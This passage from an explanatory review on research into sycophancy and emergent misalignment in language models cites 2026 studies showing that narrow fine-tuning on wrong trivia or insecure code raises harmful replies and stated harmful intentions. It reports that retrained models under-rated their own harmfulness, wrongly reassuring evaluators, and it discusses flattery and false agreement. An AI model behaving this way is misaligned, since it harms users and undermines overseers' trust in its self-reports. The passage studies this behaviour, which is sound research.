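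Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" as a whole and changed several behaviours at once. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction calculated from mixed examples contains part of each behaviour, so steering with it changes them together even if they are separate. Fine-tuning on examples that mix traits can have the same problem. But being able to steer two behaviours separately doesn't show that they arose separately. Training a model to please its users could increase both flattery and false agreement, and the two would then correlate across models.

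### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence that behaviours can move together is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and co-workers discovered it by accident while training models to write insecure code. It may take very little training. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* that fine-tuning on as few as 36 questionnaire items about antisocial traits shifted many other measures of behaviour.

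*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. The table gives average scores from 0 (harmless) to 1.

| Measure | Original models | Wrong trivia | Then correct trivia | Insecure code | Then secure code |
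|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated harmful intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

All three measures rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 across 15 models. Vaugrante and colleagues think they reflect one underlying state of alignment, but the sizes of the scores suggest otherwise. After retraining, the trivia models were about as harmful as the insecure-code models (0.43 and 0.39), yet they rated themselves far less harmful (0.14 and 0.36). If one state controlled both measures, models with similar scores on one should have had similar scores on the other. An evaluator who relied on the retrained trivia models' self-ratings would have been wrongly reassured.

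Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. Earlier work found that models misaligned by different training data shared nearly the same internal direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that these models all started from one checkpoint, so the similarity might not extend to other models. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that it doesn't extend to all training data. In an Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

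The format of the examples also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. The models also behaved worst on questions that resembled their training data. The distance between the questions and the training data, measured in the original model's activations, correlated at −0.73 with how harmful the answers were, although averaging the scores over groups of up to 20 questions probably strengthened the correlation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise found the effect highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. Narrow training can therefore shift many behaviours at once, but which ones shift, and how far, depends on both the examples and the model.
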